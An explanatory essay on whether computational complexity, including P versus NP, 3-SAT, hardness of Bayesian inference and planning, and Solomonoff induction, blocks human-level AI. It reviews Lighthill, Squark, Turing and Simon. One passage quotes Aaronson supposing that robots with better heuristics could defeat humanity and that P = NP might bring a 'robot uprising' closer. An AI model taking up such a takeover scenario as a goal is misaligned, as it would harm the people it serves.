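# Does human-level AI need algorithms that solve every hard instance?

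## Hard problems, hard instances and what the theorems rule out

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory a computer needs to solve a problem, and how quickly that need grows with the size of the input. Many tasks that seem to require intelligence, such as planning, inference from evidence and mathematical proof, belong, when stated precisely, to classes of problems that most researchers believe no method can solve quickly in every case. Some writers conclude from this that human-level AI, meaning a system that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks they perform, is out of reach. The usual reply is that people do not solve every case either, so a machine could match them without doing so. Other researchers argue that finding a human-level system, by design or by training, is itself an intractable problem.

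Everybody in this dispute appeals to the same few theorems, and much of the disagreement turns on what those theorems rule out.

### Problems, instances and fast algorithms

In complexity theory, a problem is a general question, such as whether there is a round trip through a given set of cities that is no longer than a given limit. An instance is a specific case of the problem, such as a list of forty cities, the distances between them and a limit of 3,000 kilometres. An algorithm is a precise list of instructions, and it solves the problem only if it gives the right answer on every instance.

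Computer scientists compare algorithms by how the number of steps grows with n, the size of the instance (roughly, the number of symbols needed to write it down). An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. This limit must hold for even the hardest instance of each size, so it is a limit on worst-case running time. Computer scientists usually treat polynomial time as "fast". Aaronson (2017), in *P ?= NP*, defends this convention partly on the grounds that chaining two polynomial-time procedures gives another polynomial-time procedure, whichever ordinary computer runs it. A problem is intractable if no polynomial-time algorithm solves all its instances.

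P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. For the round trip, the certificate is a route, which the computer checks by adding up the distances and comparing the total with the budget. A "no" has no obvious short certificate, because failing to find a route within the budget does not show that none exists. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

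A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Researchers prove that a problem is NP-hard by reduction, which means showing how to turn any instance of a known NP-hard problem, in polynomial time, into an instance of the new problem with the same answer. A fast algorithm for the new problem would then solve the old one quickly too. This requires only that some instances of the new problem are translations of the old hard ones, and those may look nothing like the instances people meet in practice.

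All of this hardness is conditional, because nobody has proved that P ≠ NP, though most experts expect it to be true. *Guess Which Way?* (2024) reports that in William Gasarch's three polls of researchers, the share expecting P ≠ NP rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Among the respondents Gasarch judged to have thought about it most, the 2019 share was 99%. Another summary of the 2019 poll puts the overall figure nearer 80%. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published claimed proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an analogous statement about computing polynomials with arithmetic operations. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* points out that those proofs would not settle P versus NP, though Aaronson wrote in response to them that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

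### 3-SAT, worked through

The standard example of an NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. Take three variables, each of which may be true or false, and this formula, where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃)

Each bracket is a clause. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Three variables allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 assignments, and a clause fails only when all three of its parts are false, so each clause eliminates exactly one of the eight. The clause (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) eliminates "all false", and (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) eliminates "x₁ and x₂ true, x₃ false". Four assignments remain, including "all true", so the formula is satisfiable and "all true" is a certificate that anyone can check in a few seconds. If the four remaining possible clauses on the same three variables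 are added, the formula has no solution, because every assignment violates one of the eight clauses. The obvious way to establish this is to check all eight assignments.

With n variables, the list has 2^n assignments. A machine that checks a billion assignments a second would take about 13 days to finish the list for n = 50 and about 40 trillion years for n = 100.

Some algorithms are faster than exhaustive search. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes the branching algorithm that Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985, whose running time grows as φ^n, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. According to the problem list *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, the record in August 2026 was a randomized algorithm with a base of about 1.307. At a billion steps a second, these bases give the following times.

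| Variables | 2^n | 1.618^n | 1.307^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 days | 28 seconds | under a millisecond |
| 100 | 40 trillion years | 25,000 years | 7 minutes |
| 200 | 5 × 10^43 years | 2 × 10^25 years | 6 million years |

The table makes the cleverer methods look faster than they are, because it leaves out the slower-growing factors in their running times, which can be large. A smaller base still makes much larger instances practical to solve, but there remains a size beyond which the algorithms take too long. None of these algorithms is fast on all instances, and nobody knows one that is.

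Until recently most of the field also assumed that 3-SAT needs exponential time, so that the base could never come arbitrarily close to 1. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed this assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, in 1999. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a claimed disproof. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, so for every c above 1 it is faster than c^n once n is large enough. Both companies supplied versions of their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Cook considers the matter settled, but Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are still reviewing OpenAI's proof. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports their request that nobody take their involvement as certification. If the disproofs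 hold, hundreds of papers were built on a false belief, which is some reason to give the poll numbers on P ≠ NP a little less weight. But the new running times are still more than polynomial and 3-SAT is still NP-complete, so the disproofs don't change the argument about AI.

### Where the hard formulas are

None of this shows which formulas are hard. One way to investigate is to generate formulas at random, making each clause by picking three of n variables and negating each one with probability 1/2. The difficulty then depends on the number of clauses per variable.

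When a formula has few clauses, most assignments violate very few of them, and a search soon finds one that satisfies them all. When it has very many clauses, the search reaches contradictions early and can stop. *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems* (2008) describes an easy-hard-easy pattern, with the hardest formulas close to the point where random formulas switch from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable. For formulas with many variables, that point is near 4.27 clauses per variable, or about 427 clauses for 100 variables.

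A short calculation shows why random formulas should switch from solvable to unsolvable as clauses are added. A random clause rules out one eighth of all assignments, so on average 2^n × (7/8)^m of the 2^n assignments survive m clauses. This average falls below one when m/n exceeds ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19, and beyond that ratio a large random formula almost certainly has no solution. The actual switch happens at a lower ratio because rare formulas with very many solutions raise the average. Proving exactly where it happens is difficult. The best bounds in 2008 were 3.52 and 4.506, and *Some Results on Random Mixed SAT Problems* (2023) still described the effort to prove a sharp threshold for clauses of every length as unfinished.

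Formulas near the threshold are hard, but the reason is less clear. Part of the reason seems to be the geometry of the solutions. According to *Targeting Clause Type Distributions* (2026), as the ratio rises towards the threshold, a connected region of solutions breaks into exponentially many small clusters, which then vanish. A sharp threshold alone does not make a problem hard. 2-SAT, the version with two variables per clause, has a proven threshold at one clause per variable, yet it is in P.

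Two formulas of the same problem, with the same number of variables, can differ enormously in difficulty, even though the label "NP-complete" covers both. Some theorists might caution that "hardest" here mostly means hardest for the algorithms that people have run. Formulas above the threshold are easier only in a relative sense. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random formulas well above it require exponentially long refutations by resolution, the style of reasoning behind most solvers. Random formulas are also unusually hard for their size. SAT solvers routinely handle far larger formulas from engineering, while random formulas near the 4.27 threshold remain a standard test for them and, lately, for language models.

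### Single instances and fixed sizes

If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT gives a wrong answer or no answer on infinitely many formulas. If it failed on only finitely many, a programmer could store the correct answers to those and get a polynomial-time algorithm that never fails. The theorem does not establish how common the failures are or what they look like.

It also doesn't apply to any single formula. For a single instance, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer almost instantly, and the difficulty is knowing which. Hardness in the technical sense is a property of infinite families of instances, and a particular member of a hard family may still have some regularity that makes it easy. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* lists several ways to deal with a particular instance of an NP-hard problem: exploiting such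 a regularity, accepting an approximate or probabilistic answer, using a heuristic (a method that often gives good answers quickly but guarantees neither success nor the best answer), or finding a way not to need the solution.

The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places, is NP-hard, but researchers have solved some large instances exactly. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts that by June researchers had shown that no tour could be shorter than 855,528, which left a possible saving of 69 units, less than a hundredth of one percent. Proving that Helsgaun's tour was the shortest took until May 2004. The whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one machine, and most of the recorded effort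 went into showing that no better tour existed. Researchers have since solved an instance with 85,900 cities, but neither result provides a fast method for all instances.

Chess illustrates a related point about fixed sizes. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding who wins from a given position in chess generalized to an n×n board takes exponential time, a result that does not depend on P ≠ NP. The theorem puts no limit on how well a machine can play ordinary chess, because an 8×8 board allows a finite number of positions (roughly 5 × 10^44), and a big enough table would give the right answer for each in constant time. Nobody can build that table, so the constant-time result is no help in playing the game. Programs came to beat the best human players without solving chess, and Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* uses chess and Go as counterexamples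 to the idea that a game's high computational complexity keeps machines from outplaying people.

Polynomial and exponential describe growth as n goes to infinity, but every actual task has a particular size. Aaronson compares an algorithm that takes 1.0000001^n steps with one that takes n^1000. At n = one million, the exponential expression is about 1.1 and the polynomial one is 10^6000. He answers people who want to dismiss asymptotic results on these grounds by observing that most problems in P that anyone cares about turn out to have algorithms with small exponents, while most problems outside P need c^n steps by every known method, with c well above 1. That seems right, though only as a rule of thumb, and it is why NP-hardness is worth knowing about.

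The new 3-SAT algorithms are an extreme exception. Cook quotes a bound from Shiva Kintali's simplified version of OpenAI's proof, which says that for every ε above zero, 3-SAT takes at most C × (n + m + 1)^c × 2^(εn) operations, where C and c depend on ε. A small enough ε makes the exponential part grow as slowly as one likes, but the bound allows C and c to become enormous as ε shrinks. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm overtakes brute force only above 10^10000 variables. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so nobody could ever write down a formula that large. The 10^10000 figure comes from a minor news site and deserves some caution, but the algorithm is clearly impractical. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*, Anthropic's paper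 disclaims any implication for solving formulas in practice.

### Typical inputs and one-way functions

A problem can be hard in the worst case and easy in nearly all others. Sorting is a small-scale example. Quicksort needs about n² steps to sort an unlucky list of n items, while merge sort needs about n log n. Programmers often prefer Quicksort because it is usually faster on ordinary lists. That choice is safe as long as nobody is picking lists to make Quicksort slow.

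No one knows whether P ≠ NP implies that some NP-complete problems are also hard on typical inputs. In 1995, Impagliazzo described a hypothetical world, which he called Heuristica, where P ≠ NP but every problem in NP is easy on average for any distribution of inputs that a computer could efficiently generate. Researchers have not ruled out that our world is like this.

Cryptography gives good reason to think that some problems have average-case hardness, meaning that every fast algorithm fails on a substantial share of instances drawn from a stated distribution. Whether a problem is hard in this sense depends on the distribution. Finding a factor of a random whole number is often trivial, since half of all whole numbers are even. But no known method can feasibly factor the product of two random primes, each hundreds of digits long, on an ordinary computer, even though multiplying the primes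 takes a fraction of a second. Multiplication of this kind is a candidate one-way function, which is a function that is easy to compute but that no fast algorithm can invert on more than a negligible share of random inputs.

Most modern encryption needs something like this. Worst-case hardness would not be enough, because a cipher that is unbreakable for only one key in a million is useless. John Nash recognized this in a 1955 letter to the US National Security Agency, which Aaronson quotes. His conjecture was about the "mean key computation length", the average work of breaking a cipher. He did not expect anyone to prove it, and nobody has. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, since checking a proposed inverse is easy. Nobody knows whether the converse holds, so the existence of one-way functions is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

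For some distributions, hard instances are the norm and people can generate them on demand, provided that the cryptographic assumptions banks and governments rely on daily are true. Complexity therefore can't be dismissed on the grounds that hard instances are rare. But we can't infer directly from P ≠ NP or the existence of one-way functions whether the distributions an intelligent agent meets in planning or inference resemble the ones cryptographers construct.

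### Approximate answers

The last way around the difficulty is to accept an answer that is less than optimal, which sometimes works very well. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. For most purposes, a route that good is as useful as the shortest one.

3-SAT has an approximate version called MAX-3SAT, which asks for an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. A clause on three different variables fails under only one of the eight ways of setting them, so an assignment chosen by coin tosses satisfies it with probability 7/8. Coin tosses therefore satisfy 7/8 of the clauses on average in any formula made of such clauses, even one designed to be hard. A simple procedure guarantees at least that fraction by setting the variables one at a time, always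 choosing the value that keeps the expected number of satisfied clauses as high as possible.

Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to satisfy even slightly more than the 7/8 of clauses expected from coin tosses, say 87.6% instead of 87.5%. This limit holds even for formulas in which some assignment satisfies every clause. Håstad's proof builds on the PCP theorem, a result of the early 1990s from which researchers have derived similar limits for many other NP-hard problems.

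Not all NP-hard problems are hard to approximate, and the limits vary a great deal. For cities on a flat map, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell showed in the 1990s that polynomial-time algorithms can come within any fixed percentage of the shortest tour. If the "distances" are arbitrary numbers, so that a detour may be shorter than the direct road, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tour within any constant factor of the optimum unless P = NP. Both versions are NP-hard to solve exactly. Håstad's 7/8 limit is a worst-case theorem, so an algorithm may satisfy 99% of the clauses in every formula its users give it without contradicting the theorem.

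## The case that complexity blocks a general problem solver

3-SAT and the travelling salesman problem are about formulas and routes. To get from them to a limit on AI, someone has to show that an intelligent system faces problems of the same kind and can't avoid the bad cases. People usually make this argument in fragments. In its strongest form it goes roughly like this:

1. An intelligent system must draw conclusions from incomplete evidence, plan its actions, and choose well when it can observe only part of its situation.
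2. These tasks are intractable in general: unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm gets every instance right.
3. A general intelligence must handle these tasks in general.
4. A machine that people could actually build and run can use only polynomial-time algorithms on large inputs.
5. Therefore no machine that people could actually build and run is a general intelligence.

Few people would dispute premise 1, and premise 4 is the usual convention about what counts as feasible, with exceptions for small inputs. Most of the mathematics supports premise 2.

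### Inference from evidence

Much of the exact work on inference uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows between variables, for instance from diseases to symptoms. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. Inference means working out the probability of one thing, such as flu, given observations such as a fever and no cough.

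Cooper (1990) proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. The proof works because a network can encode a Boolean formula. The size of an instance is the total size of the network's probability tables, as Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*.

Suppose the variables x₁, x₂ and x₃ in the four-clause formula from the previous section are fair coins, and each clause has a node that is true exactly when the coins satisfy it. The clause nodes are combined, two at a time, into a last node that is true only if every clause is. Four of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, so the last node has probability 4/8. With n variables, the probability is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n, which the University of Washington's *CSE 573 Assignment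 4* asks students to prove. Anyone who can tell whether this probability is above zero can therefore solve 3-SAT, and computing it exactly also gives the number of solutions, which complexity theorists believe is harder.

Cooper's result concerns the worst case over networks of any shape, with any of the variables observed. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* points out that some classes of network are much easier. In a tree-shaped network, for example, exact inference is fast.

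Estimating the probability instead of computing it exactly doesn't help in the worst case either, as Dagum and Luby showed in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard* (1993). An algorithm that always came within 0.4 of the right probability could be used to find a satisfying assignment. Given the network above and told that the last node is true, it would estimate the probability that x₁ is true. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the real probability is at least 0.1, so some satisfying assignment has x₁ true, and it is safe to fix x₁ as true. If the estimate is lower, the real probability is below 0.9, and it is safe to fix x₁ as false. Repeating this for each remaining variable produces a satisfying assignment, if one exists, after only n estimates. The method works for any margin of error below one half, and a margin of one half is useless because always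 answering 0.5 achieves it. Randomized algorithms have the same limit unless they can efficiently solve every problem in NP, which few researchers expect.

The proof depends on the observation. Without one, a computer can simulate the network a few thousand times and count how often x₁ comes up true, which estimates its probability to within a fixed margin. This method fails when the question depends on a rare observation, because hardly any of the simulations match it.

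The proof also needs probabilities at or near zero. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) restricts the pair's earlier hardness result to networks that may contain such extreme values. If the probability of each value doesn't vary too much with the variables that point to it, their randomized algorithm gives accurate estimates in polynomial time, at least when there are few observations. Huggins concludes that determinism causes the difficulty, and the clause nodes in the encoding above are completely deterministic. This is only partly reassuring, because a model of everyday life will contain plenty of near-certainties, such as that a locked door won't open or that a car without fuel won't start.

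### Planning and acting on partial information

The standard theorem about planning uses STRIPS, a notation that researchers at Stanford developed around 1970 for a robot. A STRIPS problem describes the world as a list of facts, each true or false. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. The question is whether any sequence of actions leads from the starting state to the goal.

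Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most researchers think it is larger. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every STRIPS problem.

Plans can be extremely long, which is one reason to think planning is harder than 3-SAT. Suppose an agent starts with a row of n lamps, all off, and can switch on a lamp only if all the lamps before it are on, which switches those earlier lamps off. The on/off pattern follows the binary numbers in order, so lighting all n lamps takes 2^n − 1 actions. With fifty lamps and one action per second, that is about 36 million years. So a plan isn't always a short certificate that someone could check quickly. Length alone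 doesn't make a problem hard, since anyone who spots the pattern can predict what the lamps will do. Bylander's proof goes further and encodes an arbitrary computer with limited memory, using facts for the memory's contents and actions for the program's steps.

Bylander also worked out which restrictions make planning easier. Planning remains PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. It is NP-complete if actions can make facts true but never false. It becomes tractable if every action has a single effect and no precondition requires a fact to be false. This tractable class includes a slightly modified version of the "blocks world", a table of toy blocks used in many early planning programs.

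In STRIPS, the agent knows the state of the world and exactly what each action will do. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis dropped both assumptions in 1987. In their model the world is in one of a finite number of states, each action has a cost and leads to new states with known probabilities, and the agent receives only a signal, which may be the same in several states. They asked whether some policy keeps the expected cost below a given limit over a given number of steps, no larger than the number of states. Answering this question is also PSPACE-complete, but the problem is in P if the agent can see the state.

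Partial observation makes such a difference because the best action may depend on everything the agent has seen. With two possible signals at each step, there are over a billion possible histories after thirty steps. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 1999 that without a limit on the number of steps, some questions about the best policy are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them all correctly, even with unlimited time.

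Premise 2 is therefore in good shape, though only as a claim about the worst case.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

An older version of the argument used no theorems. In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's view of AI research. The council published his survey with several replies in the *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues.

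Lighthill thought the field had disappointed its own researchers, and that one general cause was their failure to account for the "combinatorial explosion". He meant that the number of ways to combine items of knowledge grows explosively with the number of items. If a search has ten options at each step, there are 10^12 sequences of twelve steps, and a computer a thousand times faster gets only three steps further in the same time. Lighthill thought that in programs for proving theorems, the explosion had quickly cancelled out the gains from better computers.

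Stephen Cook had introduced NP-completeness only in 1971, and Lighthill based his argument on the record of disappointing programs. He observed that the programs that worked were the ones people had given a great deal of knowledge about a particular subject. He called such methods heuristic and saw reliance on them as a serious setback for the more ambitious hopes about AI, because the knowledge came from human intelligence.

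Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied in the same volume. He considered the combinatorial explosion Lighthill's only serious argument against basic research in AI, and he agreed that searching through every possibility was hopeless. But researchers had known this for years and used heuristics instead, even though these often couldn't guarantee a solution. Sutherland didn't think it mattered scientifically whether people or programs supplied the heuristics. He thought nobody could yet know how far heuristics would work with very large stores of knowledge.

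John McCarthy, a founder of the field, made a similar reply in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*. He wrote that AI researchers had recognized the explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" normally meant a device for reducing it. He admitted that some researchers had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems.

Lighthill thought machines could learn to recognize spoken words only from a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits, and blamed the combinatorial explosion. He also described the recognition of handwritten characters as completely out of reach. Ordinary phones now recognize handwriting and speech with a large vocabulary. Lighthill was right that the methods of 1972 ran into an explosion, but he had no good reason to think that every other method would. A hardness theorem is stronger in this respect because it applies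 to all algorithms, including ones nobody has thought of, though only in the worst case.

### The "magic wand" and the cost of ideal prediction

The theorems about inference and planning deal with one task at a time. *Computation complexity of AGI design* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), a mid-2010s post by Squark on the forum LessWrong, tries to connect complexity theory with general intelligence itself. Squark presents the connections as suggestive and doesn't claim to have proved anything.

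One argument is an analogy with complete problems. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would solve every problem in NP quickly, and most researchers take this as a reason to doubt that one exists. Squark sees something similar in Gödel's incompleteness theorem and suspects that a general principle rules out algorithms that are "too good to be true", such as a single "magic wand" for all problems. An AGI looks like such a wand because people could give it any problem.

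Squark admits the analogy is loose. The result about proofs concerns what a computer can do with unlimited time, so it has little to do with speed. A program that lists every possible proof will eventually find a proof of any provable statement, but for axioms strong enough to cover arithmetic, no program can always stop with the right answer about whether a statement has a proof. It is also not suspicious in itself that one algorithm solves a whole class of problems. Linear programming, the problem of finding the best value of a linear formula under linear constraints, is complete for P, so every problem in P translates into it, and computers solve it efficiently.

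The larger difficulty is with the phrase "hand it any problem", because people could give an AGI any problem without it solving every one. They can take any case to a good lawyer, and the lawyer will still lose some. An AGI would be too good to be true in the complexity theorist's sense only if it solved every problem people gave it.

Squark's argument about prediction has more mathematics behind it. It starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. Suppose the data so far are 01010101. The method considers every computer program whose output begins with those digits and gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. "Repeat 01 forever" is short, so it gets much more weight than "print 01010101 and then only ones". The prediction for the next digit is a weighted vote among the programs. Given enough data,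 this method learns any pattern that a computer could generate. But no computer can carry it out exactly, because no general procedure can tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far ever will.

Limiting every program to T steps removes that obstacle but still requires an enormous amount of computation. A program can read at most T bits of its own code in T steps, so there are up to about 2^T programs to try, and running them all takes around T × 2^T steps. At a billion steps a second, T = 100 takes about four quadrillion years, and a program can hardly do anything interesting in a hundred steps. Squark notes that the task would be easy for a machine that could quickly count the solutions to problems in NP. That makes sense because a weighted vote among programs is a kind of counting, much like the Bayesian network that counts the solutions of a formula.

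If secure ciphers exist, even a cleverer method couldn't avoid trying all the programs in every case. A cipher that turns a short secret key into a long stream of digits is a short program, so time-bounded Solomonoff induction would start to predict the stream after seeing somewhat more digits than the program and key take up. A fast method that always did as well would break the cipher. This is a stronger argument than the size of the search alone. It also shows how demanding the ideal is, since nobody considers a person less intelligent for being unable to predict an encrypted message.

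Squark links Solomonoff induction to actual intelligence by noting that people are very good at finding patterns, which Squark considers close to what the method does. One commenter doubted that the brain does anything theoretically similar. Another objected that trying everything is the best policy only when a failed attempt reveals nothing about where to look next, and real problems offer many such clues. Both objections seem right to me, though neither proves that the clues are always sufficient.

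The post also appeals to logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things that logic already settles. A 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 427 clauses either has a solution or doesn't, but someone who hasn't had time to find out might reasonably put the chance at about one half. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty because it assumes that a reasoner already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, and such a reasoner could solve 3-SAT immediately. Squark says only that the relation to P versus NP is compelling. Logical uncertainty could equally count against the argument, because a theory of it would describe how reasoners should think when they can't work everything out.

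Squark concludes that designing an AGI from scratch may be intractable, not that AGI is impossible. Squark accepts that people are general intelligences and that their brains presumably contain no "NP-oracle", a hypothetical device that instantly solves NP-complete problems.

### What "in general" has to mean

The argument depends most on premise 3, that a general intelligence must handle these tasks in general. In premise 2, "in general" means on every instance, including those built to be difficult. But when people call an intelligence general, they normally mean that it can handle many kinds of task. In this sense, premise 3 is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A system could plan well in every field people work in and still fail on a planning problem that encodes a difficult computation. The argument is valid only if premise 3 requires success on every instance.

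I think the best defence of that requirement is that the designer of a general system can't know in advance which instances it will meet. The known easy classes also leave out ordinary features of the world, such as actions with several effects, rules with almost no exceptions, and agents that see only part of what is going on. A system that relied on one of those classes would soon meet instances outside it.

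This is a good reason not to expect a guarantee of success. But a general system would fail often only if the problems it actually meets were hard on average, and none of the theorems on inference or planning shows that they are.

The requirement to solve every hard instance also doesn't follow from what researchers mean by intelligence. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) collect theorems about the limits of AI and treat intractability as one of five sources of those limits. Under intractability they list results on bottom-up approaches to machine ethics and on replacing deep neural networks with shallower ones, among others, but none that rules out general intelligence. They define intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". By that definition, a system can run out of time on some instances and still be intelligent.

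## The reply that people are not general problem solvers either

People fail on hard instances too. Nobody can read through a random 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 427 clauses and announce whether it has a solution, and no codebreaker can read a well-encrypted message just by being clever. The most common reply to the argument from complexity starts from this fact. Written out, it has four steps:

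1. A human-level system is one that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks they perform.
2. People have no fast method that solves every instance of planning, inference or proof. In the terms of Squark's post, they have no "magic wand".
3. So matching people doesn't require a magic wand.
4. So a proof that no magic wand exists would not show that human-level AI is impossible.

Step 1 is a definition, and steps 3 and 4 follow from the earlier steps, so the argument depends on step 2. But even if step 2 were false, complexity would not necessarily block human-level AI. Suppose people with pencil and paper did solve every 3-SAT formula quickly. If an ordinary computer can simulate a brain without an enormous slowdown, a simulated person would solve every formula quickly too, so a magic wand would exist and the barrier would disappear. Complexity can therefore block human-level AI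 only if people have a magic wand and ordinary computers can't efficiently simulate whatever supplies it. That claim about the physics of brains would need evidence from physics or biology.

Few researchers believe that human brains can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. Aaronson (2005) asked whether anything in the physical universe could, and suggested that a negative answer might one day be treated as a physical law. In a passage that *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, he points out that P ≠ NP would limit all classical digital computation, and plausibly human brains as much as electronic computers. That limit therefore gives no reason to expect a difference between people and machines. He adds that robots could defeat humanity without solving arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time, as long as their imperfect heuristics were better than those evolution gave people over a billion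 years. He thinks a proof that P = NP might bring a robot uprising closer but wouldn't guarantee one.

"Plausibly" is a fair hedge, because nobody has shown exactly what kind of computer a brain is. Roger Penrose has argued since the 1980s that mathematicians can see truths that no algorithm could establish, and he suggests that undiscovered physics explains how. His argument is about what algorithms can do given unlimited time. Most logicians who have examined it think it fails.

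The conclusion in step 4 is narrow. Birds fly without antigravity, so a flying machine doesn't need antigravity either. That argument would have been correct in 1700, but it wouldn't have helped anyone design an engine, and the first aeroplane was still two centuries away. Similarly, the reply doesn't establish whether engineers can build human-level AI, when they might do it or what it would cost. The existence of people shows that some physical system meets the standard on roughly 20 watts, but not that anyone can find another such system, and Squark's main claim is that finding one may be intractable.

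The reply holds whichever people set the standard, though the choice greatly affects how hard the standard is to meet. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, said in February 2026 that AGI would have all the cognitive capabilities people have. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*, he proposed testing for this by training a model on nothing later than 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes a version with a cut-off of 1901 and Einstein's 1905 papers as the target. Almost nobody alive would pass either version. But even Einstein could not solve every hard instance, and neither can humanity as a whole with all its computers.

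The reply also excuses only failures that people share. Hassabis calls current systems "jagged" because they can win gold medals at mathematics olympiads and still get elementary mathematics wrong. Das reports in *Modern systems good but inconsistent* that when an interviewer asked whether people are jagged too, Hassabis disagreed and said that experts don't make mistakes on trivial problems. That claim is too strong, since in 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then the world chess champion, overlooked a mate in one against the program Deep Fritz. But people remember that game because such lapses are rare. A machine that often fails on easy instances is below the human level, and P ≠ NP does not excuse those failures.

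### From Turing to the forums

Alan Turing gave an early version of the reply in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947. In the 1930s he and others had proved that no machine can always tell whether a statement has a proof. Some people took this to show that a machine must fall short of a mathematician. Turing answered that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and that the theorems set no limit on the intelligence of a machine that makes no claim to infallibility. He asked for fair play for machines, since mathematicians also blunder when they try out new techniques, and their colleagues give them another chance.

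Turing's theorems concern machines with unlimited time, so they have nothing to do with P and NP, but the same reasoning applies. In both cases a theorem rules out a method that never fails, and an opponent of AI assumes without argument that intelligence requires such a method.

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, argued in the mid-1950s that people have neither the information nor the computing capacity to compare every option and pick the best, as the economic theory of the time assumed they did. Instead they "satisfice", meaning they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard. Someone selling a house might set a price and accept the first offer above it, without working out the best policy for all the offers that might still come.

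Satisficing can save a lot of work. If one option in twenty is good enough, a person who examines options at random will need about twenty tries on average, whether there are thousands of options or billions. But the saving depends on good options being common. In random 3-SAT formulas with 100 variables and 427 clauses, only about one assignment in 6 × 10^24 satisfies every clause on average, and someone who needs all the clauses satisfied can't settle for less. So satisficing explains how people manage without an algorithm that solves every hard instance only where good enough options are common.

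The reply appeared in a 2009 LessWrong discussion about whether methods that work on small AI problems can scale to large ones. When someone asked for an example of an algorithm that doesn't scale, a commenter answered that no algorithm for an NP-hard problem scales, assuming P ≠ NP, and added that the existence of intelligent beings is evidence that AI doesn't require solving NP-hard problems. Both statements are a little imprecise. SAT solvers scale well on many formulas from engineering. People solve instances of NP-hard problems whenever they plan a day of errands, so their existence is evidence only that intelligence doesn't require solving every instance.

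The same commenter complained that nothing in AI had ever grown from toy problems to human level, apart from a few party tricks such as a chess program. The complaint is now dated, but it was consistent with the rest of the comment, because someone can believe both that complexity is no barrier to human-level AI and that the field is making no progress.

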